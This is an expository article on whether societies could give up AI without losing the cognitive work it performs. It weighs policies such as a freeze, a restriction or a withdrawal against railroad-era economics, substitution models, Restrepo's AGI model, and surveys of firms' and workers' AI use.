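# Whether societies could forgo AI without losing the cognitive functions it performs

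## What giving up AI would mean

Forgoing artificial intelligence (AI) means choosing to do without some or all of it. A society might stop developing more capable systems, keep AI out of certain kinds of work, or switch off systems that people already use. Most such proposals come from people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Critics reply that societies depend on AI too heavily to give it up, or soon will.

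There is a simple answer to the critics. Translating a letter, writing a program and reading an X-ray are all things that people did for a living before AI did them. If employers switched because AI costs less, they could switch back and pay more. In four steps:

1. AI does cognitive work that people can also do.
2. Organisations choose AI for this work mainly because it is cheaper.
3. Giving AI up would therefore cost money, but society would lose none of the functions that AI performs.
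4. So restraint is feasible.

The argument has no standard source, though several writers come close to parts of it. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, defends the conclusion with a historical example. Regulation made new nuclear power plants uneconomical in the United States, and from 1978 the country built none until 2023, while the rest of the economy kept growing, if probably a little more slowly. Heninger suggests that someone told in 1978 about the coming halt in construction would have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger thinks AI could likewise be halted without such a disaster. But when construction stopped, people did not have to do a reactor's work by hand, and existing reactors kept running.

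In *Might I Be Wrong About Artificial Intelligence?*, Spodek goes further and doubts that anyone would miss AI at all, whereas people would miss eyeglasses or pressure cookers. On that view, giving up AI would leave nothing to replace. The number of people who use AI every week is hard to reconcile with this, although Spodek responds by comparing AI with street opiates.

The most instructive precedent is the spread of computers through government and business. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot Eliza, looked back on it in 1976. In a passage quoted in *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008), he wrote that the computer "was not a prerequisite to the survival of modern society" after the war, but that institutions had since grown around it until nobody could remove it without wrecking them. His first point could open the four-step argument, but his second is that argument's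 main difficulty, since people who could do a job before a machine arrived may be unable to take it back afterwards. In reply to Carr, the writer Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, found that it read just as well, and concluded that a technology can be indispensable and still be good. That may be true, but it doesn't help show that AI is dispensable.

### What a cognitive function is

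A cognitive function is a piece of mental work that a society relies on, such as translating a text or reading a scan. The result defines it, whoever or whatever produces that result. (Psychologists use the same phrase for the faculties of a single mind, such as memory, which is a different matter.)

The cognitive functions that AI performs are usually parts of jobs rather than whole jobs. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) notes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist does, but that a radiologist has twenty-six other tasks, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reviewed 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That review predates today's AI systems, and its results would probably be different now. It still makes sense to reason about tasks, because people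 would have to take back the tasks AI performs if they gave it up.

Suppose a company receives fifty foreign-language contracts a month, each 10,000 words long, and an AI system translates each one in minutes. If the company gave up AI and hired translators who each manage 2,500 words a day, one contract would take one translator four days, and all fifty would take ten translators working twenty days a month. With only two translators, the company could still translate ten contracts a month, but the other forty would go untranslated. Translation would also be slower. A contract that arrived on Monday for signature on Wednesday would miss the date unless four translators split it between them, and they might then translate the same legal term in four different ways. Quality could improve, though, if the translators knew contract law better than the software did.

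If a society gives up AI, people may still perform a function but do less of it, do it worse or do it more slowly. The claim that giving up AI costs only money has to hold for all three losses. Money can restore much of what is lost. Eight more translators, for example, would clear the company's translation backlog, but there may not be enough translators for this company and every other company hiring at the same time.

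### Freeze, restriction and withdrawal

People who talk about stopping AI have quite different things in mind, and the differences decide which functions are at risk.

A freeze stops the development of more capable AI while existing systems stay in use. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes what a freeze would require. Governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories produce them, and restrict research that would let developers get round the limit. Inference, or running models that are already trained, would stay legal as long as the existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.

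Under such a rule, the company in the example keeps its translation software. A freeze doesn't remove any function AI performs today, as long as it allows some upkeep. A spam filter that nobody retrains, for example, gets worse as spammers change their wording. Peter Barnett's version would permit training runs that use little computing power or serve narrow, safe purposes.

A freeze on AI would give up future benefits, and estimates of their size differ enormously. Matthew Barnett, in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, cites simple growth models in which AI that can substitute for human labour raises economic growth tenfold or more. If these models are right, pausing AI now would resemble pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison is a good one, but it supports both sides. A society that froze electricity in 1880 would have kept its gas lamps and steam engines and lost nothing it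 had, but it would have gone without refrigerators and radio and could not have known what it was missing. The four-step argument does not cover losses like these, because nobody yet performs the functions in question. Heninger replies that plenty of progress remains possible without AI, with fusion power and space colonisation as the favourite examples.

A restriction bars AI from some uses but allows others. For example, a country might ban AI diagnosis but allow AI translation. Only the banned functions are at risk, and a known profession has to take them over, so the cost of a restriction is easier to estimate in advance than that of the other policies.

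Some restrictions are based on the type of system instead of its use. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, adopts the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build AI that is autonomous, general or highly intelligent, perhaps two of these at once, but never all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence, while self-driving cars also have autonomy. Sharpe would permit the language models of 2025 because they were intelligent and general but did not plan and act for themselves. Developers now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, so a rule that would have allowed the leading products in 2025 might prohibit many of them today.

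A plan can also combine these categories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long moratorium on advanced AI that would still allow narrow systems for biology and medicine, and would permit more activities as researchers come to understand AI better.

A withdrawal ends the use of AI systems that people already rely on. Every function those systems perform would be lost unless people could take the work back. Few people propose this outright, but some come close. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, treats getting rid of advanced AI chips as a serious option. The chips that train new models also run the old ones, so removing them would end many current services.

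A freeze can also turn into a withdrawal that nobody wanted. Rival states might agree to a freeze but not trust the devices meant to distinguish permitted computing from forbidden training. As a last resort, Peter Barnett writes, they might power down their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would end the economic benefits of running existing models and make the agreement far more expensive to keep. The argument that a freeze would preserve the functions AI already performs therefore depends on the monitoring working.

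### Which AI

The phrase "giving up AI" doesn't specify how much of computing counts as AI. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, public debate has mostly been about large language models and the agents built on them. These models learn from vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any task that people can describe. Machine learning is much older than these models, and it also ranks search results, filters spam, flags suspicious card payments and recommends products. Brynjolfsson's examples of AI uses in January 2022 included inventory management, product recommendations and medical diagnosis.

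Most advocates of restraint don't object to spam filters. But measures aimed at hardware can still make it hard to separate the AI they oppose from the technology they accept. *Stop AI*, also from The Real AI, uses its title to mean an indefinite global pause. One reader objected that dismantling the AI chip supply chain amounted to saying "let's give up on computers".

The claim that people can do the work fits the newer systems much better than the older ones. Language models learned from human writing, and most of what they produce is the sort of thing people produce. But Brynjolfsson lists scanning billions of web pages for the most relevant one as something machines do well, and no staff of librarians could do that for each query at any wage. Similarly, bank clerks can judge a single odd payment but could not check every payment while the customer waits at the till. A withdrawal broad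 enough to include search and fraud detection would eliminate functions that people never performed at their present scale and that societies have had decades to build around. The current dispute is about general-purpose models and agents, which is what "AI" means when used without qualification.

### What AI does in late 2026

These systems translate, write and repair software, answer questions, summarise documents and help doctors read images, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products and that ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office work and programming, have more than 35 million weekly users. That is about 3 per cent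 of the total, though many people also use the ordinary chatbot for work.

Surveys of how AI has changed people's work give a better idea of what would stop without it than user counts, which mainly show how far AI has spread. *AI is a common workplace tool* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,021 US adults by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. Half had used AI in the past week. Half of the users with jobs used it at least as much for work as for private purposes. In this group, 27 per cent said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21 per cent said they had started doing new tasks because of it.

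The four-step argument fits the 27 per cent well, because an employee who has AI summarise a report could read the report instead. It fits the 21 per cent badly. Epoch AI's example of a new task is a data analysis that would ordinarily require the worker to know how to code. Without AI, that worker could not go back to doing the analysis by hand, having never done it that way, so the employer would have to hire an analyst or go without the analysis again. Epoch AI did not collect details of the tasks, so it is not known how many of them anyone would pay a specialist to do.

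### Which evidence bears on which step

Researchers can test whether people are able to do the work AI does by comparing AI with experts on the same task. An AI result that no person had reached is evidence that they can't. In a thought experiment by Brynjolfsson, Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, builds machines that do all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. Productivity soars, but the Greeks still have only clay pots and horse-drawn carts, because most of the value that economies have created since then comes from goods and services that did not exist at the time. People can in principle resume old work that AI does more cheaply, but no former workforce exists for work that AI made possible.

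Adoption surveys and cost comparisons can help establish whether organisations choose AI mainly for its price, but a lower price is seldom the only advantage. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* observes that automation tools such as dishwashers and electronic toll takers often work "better, cheaper, and faster" than people. An electronic toll gate saves wages and also removes the queue, which would return if people collected the tolls again.

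The argument that societies could forgo AI is strongest for what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technologies". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains these as automation just good enough to adopt but no more productive than the workers it replaces. Acemoglu's example, in an MIT Sloan article, is Tesla's attempt to automate its California assembly plant completely, which led to delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later admitted was a mistake. Societies would lose almost nothing by giving up a so-so technology, but they would lose more by giving up AI as it improves.

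Several kinds of evidence help show whether a society that gave up AI could pay to replace what it lost. Economic theory describes how readily one input can substitute for another, headcounts show whether enough people exist to do the work, and bans, outages and companies that gave work back to people show what happens when AI is removed. Evidence on deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it, is also relevant. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations which replace staff with AI make visible savings but gradually lose skills they would need later, until a society "no longer knows how to sustain what it still depends on". If that is right, there might be nobody with the right skills to hire, even if the money were available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related argument that an organisation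 may keep every legal right to switch a system off but lack a workable alternative, and so lose control of it in practice. It also names remedies, including independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and transition procedures that staff have tried out. Both papers argue about mechanisms, and only studies of real workers and shutdowns can show how strong those mechanisms are.

To get from "it costs only money" to "restraint is feasible", the argument needs an estimate of the cost, which it does not give. A function that would take half of national income to staff is, in practice, lost. A society may also refuse to pay a cost it can afford. The best guides to whether it would pay are the history of other technologies that societies gave up and the politics of AI itself. Peter Barnett lists societal dependence among the developments that could deprive governments of the option of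 restraint, and rates it difficult to reverse. He thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate drawbacks of stopping, but expects those drawbacks to become more obvious as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life.

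## What economic theory says is lost when a cheaper input is given up

In 1964 the economist Robert Fogel published a study of how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads. He thought the widespread use of railroads didn't show that American growth depended on them, though most historians assumed it did. If trains had been only slightly cheaper than canal boats and otherwise just as good, every shipper would have switched to trains, but the country would have gained almost nothing.

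The popularity of AI suggests that people find it better or cheaper than the alternatives, but it doesn't show by how much. It is therefore also weak evidence of how much would be lost by giving AI up.

### The social saving of the railroads

Fogel measured the difference with what he called the social saving, which is the extra cost of getting the same work done by the next best means if a technology did not exist. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the formula:

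social saving = (unit cost without the technology − unit cost with it) × quantity used with it

If AI translation costs $20 a contract and a human translator costs $1,000, the social saving for the company that translates fifty contracts a month is $980 a contract, or $49,000 a month.

How much the United States would have lost without railroads depended almost entirely on the next best means of transport. If wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving from railroads would have exceeded a third of national income. But the country also had rivers and canals, so the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was only about 1 per cent. Railroads were harder to replace for shipments within a region, because much farmland lay far from any waterway. Fogel therefore considered how Americans would have adapted. He studied the terrain and plotted 37 additional canals, totalling 5,000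 miles, that would have covered their costs. He also allowed for better roads and assumed that farmers would have abandoned the remotest land. These adaptations reduced the saving on shipments within regions to as little as 0.8 per cent of national output. Without them, Fogel estimated that the saving on all freight was no more than 4.7 per cent.

A memorial article, *In Memorium Robert W Fogel*, gives a total of 6 to 7 per cent and notes that railroads saved much more in countries such as Mexico, where the substitutes were poorer. Similarly, within the United States, the economic historian Albert Fishlow attributed only 8 per cent of the total saving to the busy trunk lines, which mostly ran alongside good waterways. By the same reasoning, the most used AI services may not be the ones a society would miss most.

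The method can overstate a loss, because it assumes that people would buy just as much at the higher price. The company in the example would be unlikely to pay $1,000 to translate a routine contract that it now translates for $20. If it paid for ten translations and skipped the other forty, it would lose less than $49,000, since the skipped ones cannot have been worth $1,000 each. Leunig calculates that if a technology cuts a price to a tenth, and demand rises by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in price, the true benefit is only 26 per cent of the social saving. For a thousandfold price cut, Leunig's formula gives less than 1 per cent. Multiplying the billions of answers that chatbots produce by an expert's hourly fee would therefore give an enormous figure that is a poor measure of the loss.

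Critics also found ways the method can understate a loss. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport let other industries grow large enough to cut their own costs, and that these gains might be ten times the social saving. David gave no examples. Leunig calls the claim very strong, but offers the example of the mail-order firm Sears, which had a 786-page catalogue by 1897. Canal boats could not have supported such a business. McClelland pointed out that nobody knows what canals would have charged if they had carried the traffic of 1890. Likewise, we can't know from translators' current fees what they would charge if AI disappeared.

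### Why the estimates grew

Later economists repeated Fogel's thought experiment with better data. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured how well the railroad network connected each county to markets and estimated how much value farmland would have lost without it. Their total, 3.2 per cent of national output, was close to Fogel's. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, revised the estimate substantially by looking at manufacturing and dropping the assumption that markets were efficient.

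In the census data, businesses in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. In a perfectly competitive economy the two would be equal. The gap could exist because firms charged more than their costs, or because they could not borrow enough to expand. When there is such a gap and a factory shrinks, society loses a dollar's worth of goods for every 80 cents' worth of inputs it frees. Fogel counted the higher cost of moving goods, but not this 20-cent loss on each dollar's worth of goods that would no longer have been made.

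Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, with the population held fixed, this effect would have lowered national productivity by 5.5 per cent in 1890. They add this to the 2.7 per cent they take from Fogel for transport costs, which makes the total about three times Fogel's figure. They also estimate that if immigrants had stayed away or left until the remaining workers were as well off as before, the population would have been 66 per cent smaller and the productivity loss would have been 26.7 per cent. The fixed-population estimate is the better guide to AI, since a country that gave up AI would presumably keep most of its people. In that case, workers' real wages fall by about a third in the model.

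Some of the other results bear on AI policy more directly. All of them come from the version in which population can fall, so the proportions matter more than the levels:

| What the United States has in 1890 | Loss of productivity |
|---|---|
| No railroads | 26.7% |
| No railroads, but Fogel's extra canals | 23.5% |
| Only the railroads of 1860 | 15.6% |
| Only the railroads of 1870 | 9.9% |
| All the railroads, at double the price | 8.7% |
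| Only the railroads of 1880 | 2.6% |

The canals, Fogel's main reason for thinking the country could have coped, offset only 12 per cent of the loss. Doubling the price of rail transport does about a third as much damage as removing the railroads, so a heavy tax on a technology can be far milder than a ban. Stopping construction, the railroad version of a freeze, causes little loss at first and more with each decade.

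These figures depend on the gaps between revenue and cost. If the gaps existed in manufacturing but not in farming, the loss without railroads would fall from 26.7 to 16.5 per cent, and if there were none, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's extra loss would disappear. In American manufacturing in 1997, the gaps were still there and were roughly twice as large as in the nineteenth-century data. If AI helps businesses expand in markets with such gaps, the social saving will understate the loss from withdrawing it.

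### A cost index for giving up AI

Both kinds of error in the social saving come from how people respond when something becomes expensive. Economists measure that response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily an economy replaces one input with others when its price rises. If σ is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of AI's work leads the economy to use about 0.5 per cent less of it, relative to everything else. If σ is zero, the economy needs the same amount whatever the price, just as a drug company needs a translated label before it can sell abroad.

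A standard formula combines σ with two other numbers. One is s, the share of all spending that goes to AI. The other is the cost ratio k, which is what it costs to have people do a task, divided by what it costs to have AI do it to the same standard. If the cost of producing everything is 1 with AI, then without it the cost is

P = [(1 − s) + s·k^(1 − σ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the formula becomes P = k^s instead. Suppose AI takes 1 per cent of spending, people cost ten times as much, and σ is 0.5. The square root of ten is 3.16, so the bracket comes to 0.99 + 0.0316, or 1.0216. Squaring that gives 1.044, so costs rise by 4.4 per cent.

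The formula takes as given the four-step argument's premise that people can do everything AI does, at a price. The next table keeps s at 1 per cent and varies the rest. It also shows how much of AI's former work people would do if the economy kept its total output the same and adjusted to the higher price at the lowest cost.

| σ | Rise in costs, k = 10 | Work still done, k = 10 | Rise in costs, k = 1,000 | Work still done, k = 1,000 |
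|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 100% | elevenfold | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 32% | 71% | 4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 10% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1% | 1% | almost none |

Even if AI is only cheaper than the alternatives, the loss from giving it up could be too small to notice or too large for any economy to survive. If total costs rise elevenfold, the same resources produce an eleventh of what they did, and 91 per cent of all spending goes on work that used to take 1 per cent of it.

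The table also shows a problem with the claim that society would lose none of the functions AI performs, which is true only in the top row. In the bottom row the loss is tiny because the economy has almost stopped using the function and does something else instead. This may be sensible. If AI writes product descriptions that hardly anyone reads, a shop can leave them out. But that is a different reason not to worry from the one in the argument, which was that people would take over the work.

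When σ is above 1, the loss has an upper limit. At σ = 2, it cannot exceed about 1 per cent even if k is infinite, meaning that people cannot do the work at any price. At σ = 1 or below, there is no such limit. Whether losing work that people cannot do, such as a proof no mathematician could have found or a web search no librarian could perform, defeats the case for restraint therefore depends on whether the rest of the economy can work around its absence.

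The formula holds wages fixed, but a real withdrawal of AI would change them. If every company hired translators at once, translators' pay would rise, and k would rise with it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which the effect of AI on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. More AI raises wages when AI and workers complement each other and lowers them when the two are close substitutes, so in the second case taking AI away should raise wages again. The four-step argument assumes that people are close substitutes for AI, and in that case replacing AI would cost more than current wages suggest.

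### Why a small share of spending does not prove a small loss

Hulten's theorem, published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978, seems to offer a way to estimate the loss from spending on AI alone, without knowing σ. It states that when one producer in an efficient economy becomes slightly less productive, the whole economy's productivity falls by the size of that change multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of national output. If AI's sales are 1 per cent of output and AI becomes 10 per cent less productive, the economy as a whole becomes about 0.1 per cent less productive. No other information is needed, not even how many other industries rely on AI, because in a competitive market the price of a thing already reflects what a little more of it is worth to its buyers.

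Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) points out that Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4 per cent of American output. Applied to large failures, the theorem would imply that losing either would do equal harm, which is implausible. If Walmart closed, its customers would go to other shops, but those shops would close too if the power stations did.

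Baqaee and Farhi show that electricity and Walmart differ in how their sales shares change after a shock. When electricity runs short, buyers bid up the price of what remains and electricity's share of spending rises, so each further cut does more damage than the one before. Walmart's share would shrink as its customers left, so each further cut would do less damage. Hulten's theorem estimates the damage using the share before the shock. Baqaee and Farhi's correction, which is still an approximation, uses the average of the shares before and after.

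They apply it to the oil crises of the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1979, spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 to 7.6 per cent of world output, while oil production fell about 13 per cent below its trend. Multiplying that shortfall by oil's 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7 per cent, gives 0.61 per cent, nearly three times as much. That is still a modest loss, but it came from losing about an eighth of the oil, and the 1972 share would be a poor guide to what would happen if all of it disappeared. In 2022 Baqaee and other economists used similar reasoning to estimate what Germany would lose without Russian gas.

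Hulten's theorem is exact for shocks of any size only when σ equals 1, because spending shares then stay the same when prices change. A prediction based on AI's 1 per cent share of spending would therefore match the σ = 1 row of the cost table, where costs rise by 7 per cent when k is 1,000. If σ is 0.5, costs rise ten times as much, and the share of spending on AI's former work grows from 1 to 24 per cent.

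For broad industries, Baqaee and Farhi use an elasticity of 0.9 between the things consumers buy, 0.5 between a business's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital, and close to zero between one purchased input and another. These figures are only a rough guide, because they describe industries before language models and over a period of a few years. Still, they suggest that a sudden loss of something most businesses use would fall in the upper half of the table. Baqaee and Farhi also note that companies within an industry are usually good substitutes for one another. A business that loses one AI supplier can switch to another, so an easy recovery from one supplier's failure is little evidence of how the economy would cope without AI altogether.

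The damage from a large shock also depends heavily on how quickly workers and capital can move into the affected industry, as Baqaee explains in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021). If an economy switched AI off overnight, it would have to manage with the translators and radiologists it already had, whereas giving AI up over ten years would leave time to train more.

### Restrepo's model of an automated economy

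All these calculations start from an economy in which AI is a small part of spending. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models the opposite extreme, an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of economically valuable work with computing power, or compute. Each task needs a finite amount of compute to match what one person does, though that amount may be so large that using a person is cheaper.

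Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else it becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, and its price stays finite. Hospitality, literature and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be too.

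As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. People may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then approaches

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s)) + N

Here Q is total compute and A is the output from one more unit of it. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most computationally demanding task they can do. N is the output of people whose best work is supplementary and not automated.

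In today's economy, workers and machines mostly need each other, and losing either would cripple production. In Restrepo's long run, output depends on the sum of compute and human labour, so people become one more source of an input that data centres supply in far larger quantities. A worker who competes with AI earns the value of the compute their work saves (A times CEU(s)). Wages stop rising as the economy grows, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

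Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before. They would do so if it paid better than working alongside AGI. This is close to a mathematical version of the four-step argument, but Restrepo uses it to show that AGI doesn't harm workers collectively, not that society could give AGI up.

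### What the model implies if compute is withdrawn

Restrepo does not consider taking the compute away again, so what follows is an inference from the equations.

Without compute, people have to go back to doing all the bottleneck work, in whatever proportions their skills allow, and output returns to what it was before AGI. Setting Q to zero in the formula for output gives a different result, A times people's compute equivalents, plus N, which is wrong because the formula holds only when compute is abundant.

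Suppose an economy has two bottleneck tasks, growing food and keeping accounts, and its output is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. It has 80 farmers and 20 accountants, who cannot do each other's jobs. Without AI, it produces the square root of 80 × 20, which is 40. Now add compute that can do the work of 300 people in either task. Output is highest, at 200, when each task gets the work of 200 people. Compute earns 150 of this and people earn 50, which is more than the 40 they earned before, as Restrepo's argument requires.

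If the economy then gives up its compute, output falls from 200 to 40, a loss of 160, which is more than the 150 that compute was earning. A lemma in Restrepo's appendix implies that, in general, losing all compute reduces output by at least the income that compute receives. This is because the least useful unit of compute sets the price for every unit, so the market price understates what the whole stock is worth. If compute earns 2 per cent of income, the economy would lose at least 2 per cent of its output without it, and the minimum loss rises to 75 per cent if compute earns 75 per cent of income. In the model, idle chips have no other use, but a real society could spend some of the money and electricity on something else.

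The example so far assumes that the 20 accountants still know how to keep accounts. If only ten do, output falls to about 28, well below where the economy began. If none do, it falls to zero, however many farmers there are. The no-AGI zone's output is therefore limited by its members' skills, and in bottleneck work a shortage of one skill makes the others less productive.

Discoveries made with AI would reduce the loss, because they would remain after the AI had gone. When Restrepo adds science to the model, the state of technology becomes a separate term that multiplies output, so an economy with its skills intact could end up richer than it was before AGI. In the example, if AI research had doubled the output of all human work, withdrawal would leave output at 80 instead of 40. This applies only to discoveries that people can use without AI, such as a new drug, and may not apply to a chip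 design that only an AI system can maintain.

In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several assumptions that this inference also depends on. One is constant returns to scale, meaning that a tenth of the people with a tenth of the equipment produce a tenth of the output. Without constant returns, a small group that left the AI economy could be worse off than its members were when everyone worked the old way. Thompson and colleagues also observe that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals may limit production whatever happens to AI. Restrepo concedes that if other resources are scarce, a no-AGI zone has to compete for them with the AGI economy. This matters most for a country that gives up AI on its own, because it would have to compete for energy and minerals on world markets with richer countries that had kept AI. A worldwide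 withdrawal would avoid this problem.

Thompson and colleagues are also less sure that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from here to full automation might leave workers worse off. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Extreme inequality could also give the owners of AI so much political power that workers no longer receive what their work is worth. If so, society might lose a great deal of output by giving up AI, while workers would lose little or nothing.

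Giving up AI would not affect some work at all. People watch athletics to see other people compete, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace work whose value lies in a person's doing it. They also expect the transition to be slow, because in October 2025 many tasks still cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. Giving up AI for such a task loses nothing, since employers have no financial reason to use it. The loss grows as AI's costs fall below those of the people it replaces, and it is largest where the work is a bottleneck and the people who used to do it have moved to other jobs.

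## Why organisations adopt AI, and how its cost compares with people's

Few firms give lower costs as a main reason for their interest in AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) is based on a telephone survey of 3,500 UK businesses between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked the 942 that used AI, planned to use it or were considering it for their main reasons, and firms could name several. Of these firms, 65 per cent named efficiency or productivity, 12 per cent cost reduction, 6 per cent new or better products, and 5 per cent quality or accuracy.

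Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, which draws on a December 2025 survey of about 6,000 firms in twelve countries. Of the firms that used AI, 33 per cent wanted to improve their core processes and 28 per cent other processes, such as administration. Another 15 per cent wanted to reduce personnel costs, 13 per cent to support research and innovation, and 10 per cent to offer more products or services. The share that wanted to reduce personnel costs was highest in trade, at 21 per cent, and lowest in information technology and research, at 9 per cent.

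The second step of the four-step argument is that organisations choose AI mainly because it is cheaper. Taken literally, these answers contradict that, but "efficiency" often means lower cost. A firm that gets the same reports out of fewer paid hours has saved money, even if its managers call it productivity. On the UK figures, cost could have motivated anywhere from 12 to 77 per cent of firms. Neither survey has a separate figure for speed, which firms presumably also count as efficiency.

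Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In Luxinnovation's *2026 AI and GenIA Survey*, 64 per cent of the companies surveyed in Luxembourg included cost savings among the benefits they expected from AI, but a firm can expect savings without adopting AI to achieve them. Firms' stated reasons may also be poor predictors of later outcomes. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

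Ferrando and colleagues found that firms making significant use of AI were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to have taken on staff in the previous three months, after allowing for size, sector and country. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be keener on AI, but it counts against the idea that firms mostly adopt it to replace staff. About 60 per cent of the firms in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* expected AI to have no effect on their employment over the next three years, and about 20 per cent expected it to reduce employment.

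Firms tend to use AI for work that people know how to do. In a survey that the Banque de France (2026) conducted between February and April, 74 per cent of French firms that had adopted AI used it mainly in support functions such as marketing, administration and finance, which existed long before language models.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that people will use AI agents to search, compare and negotiate in markets on their behalf, either to make better decisions than they would alone or to make decisions of similar or even lower quality with far less cost and effort. "Efficiency" can refer to either motive, but the four-step argument needs the second. A house buyer who uses an agent to avoid an evening of reading listings could go back to reading them, and might even choose better. But if the agent reads every listing in the country and finds a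 house that no estate agent would have found, the buyer could not get the same result from an evening's reading.

### Work that moved from people to AI

Surveys of workers give more direct evidence of replacement. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, conducted with Ipsos in July, about ten common work tasks. Twenty per cent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The most common was data analysis, at 7.1 per cent of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7 per cent and maintaining records at 5.3 per cent.

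People did all of these tasks before AI did, so the tasks fit the four-step argument well. But they are a small part of what AI does. Most respondents who used AI for a task used it for only part of that task, and would have to do that part themselves without AI.

In the survey that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in March, 27 per cent of people who used AI for work said it had replaced some of their tasks, and most of them had not taken on any new ones because of it. Of the 21 per cent who said they had started new tasks because of AI, nearly half had not given up any old ones.

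Self-reports like these can't show whether the coworker who used to do a task lost their job, moved to other work or kept the same job. They also can't show what the task cost before and after, or whether the result is as good. In the July survey, workers used 66 per cent of AI's outputs unchanged or with minor edits, which could mean that the outputs were good or that nobody read them closely. Workers said they saved time on 53 per cent of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, while about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI notes that people may hand over more of a task when they are in a hurry or when AI does that task well.

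In a survey reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, workers estimated in March 2026 how many more hours they would have needed without AI. A quarter said less than one hour, 31 per cent said one to two, 15 per cent said three to four and another 15 per cent said more than four. Ten per cent said they had saved no time, and 3 per cent said they had lost time. Nobody can check these estimates, because nobody observed the same week without AI.

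Experiments can do better, but they still leave much uncertain. The evaluation group METR randomly assigned 246 programming jobs to be done with or without the AI tools of early 2025, and the experienced developers who did them took 19 per cent longer with AI. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on anything from 3 to 82 per cent of the jobs. The range is wide because each job was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Those tools are now far out of date, but the same problem applies to newer ones.

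### What the same work costs

The cost ratio between people and AI depends heavily on whether both are held to the same standard. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tested AI on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours. The researchers calculated the cost of the human work by multiplying the hours by the occupation's median wage. Other experts compared AI's results with a person's without being told which was which.

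When OpenAI announced the study, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. Lijo contrasts this with the study's own estimate that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert checked each result and redid the bad ones.

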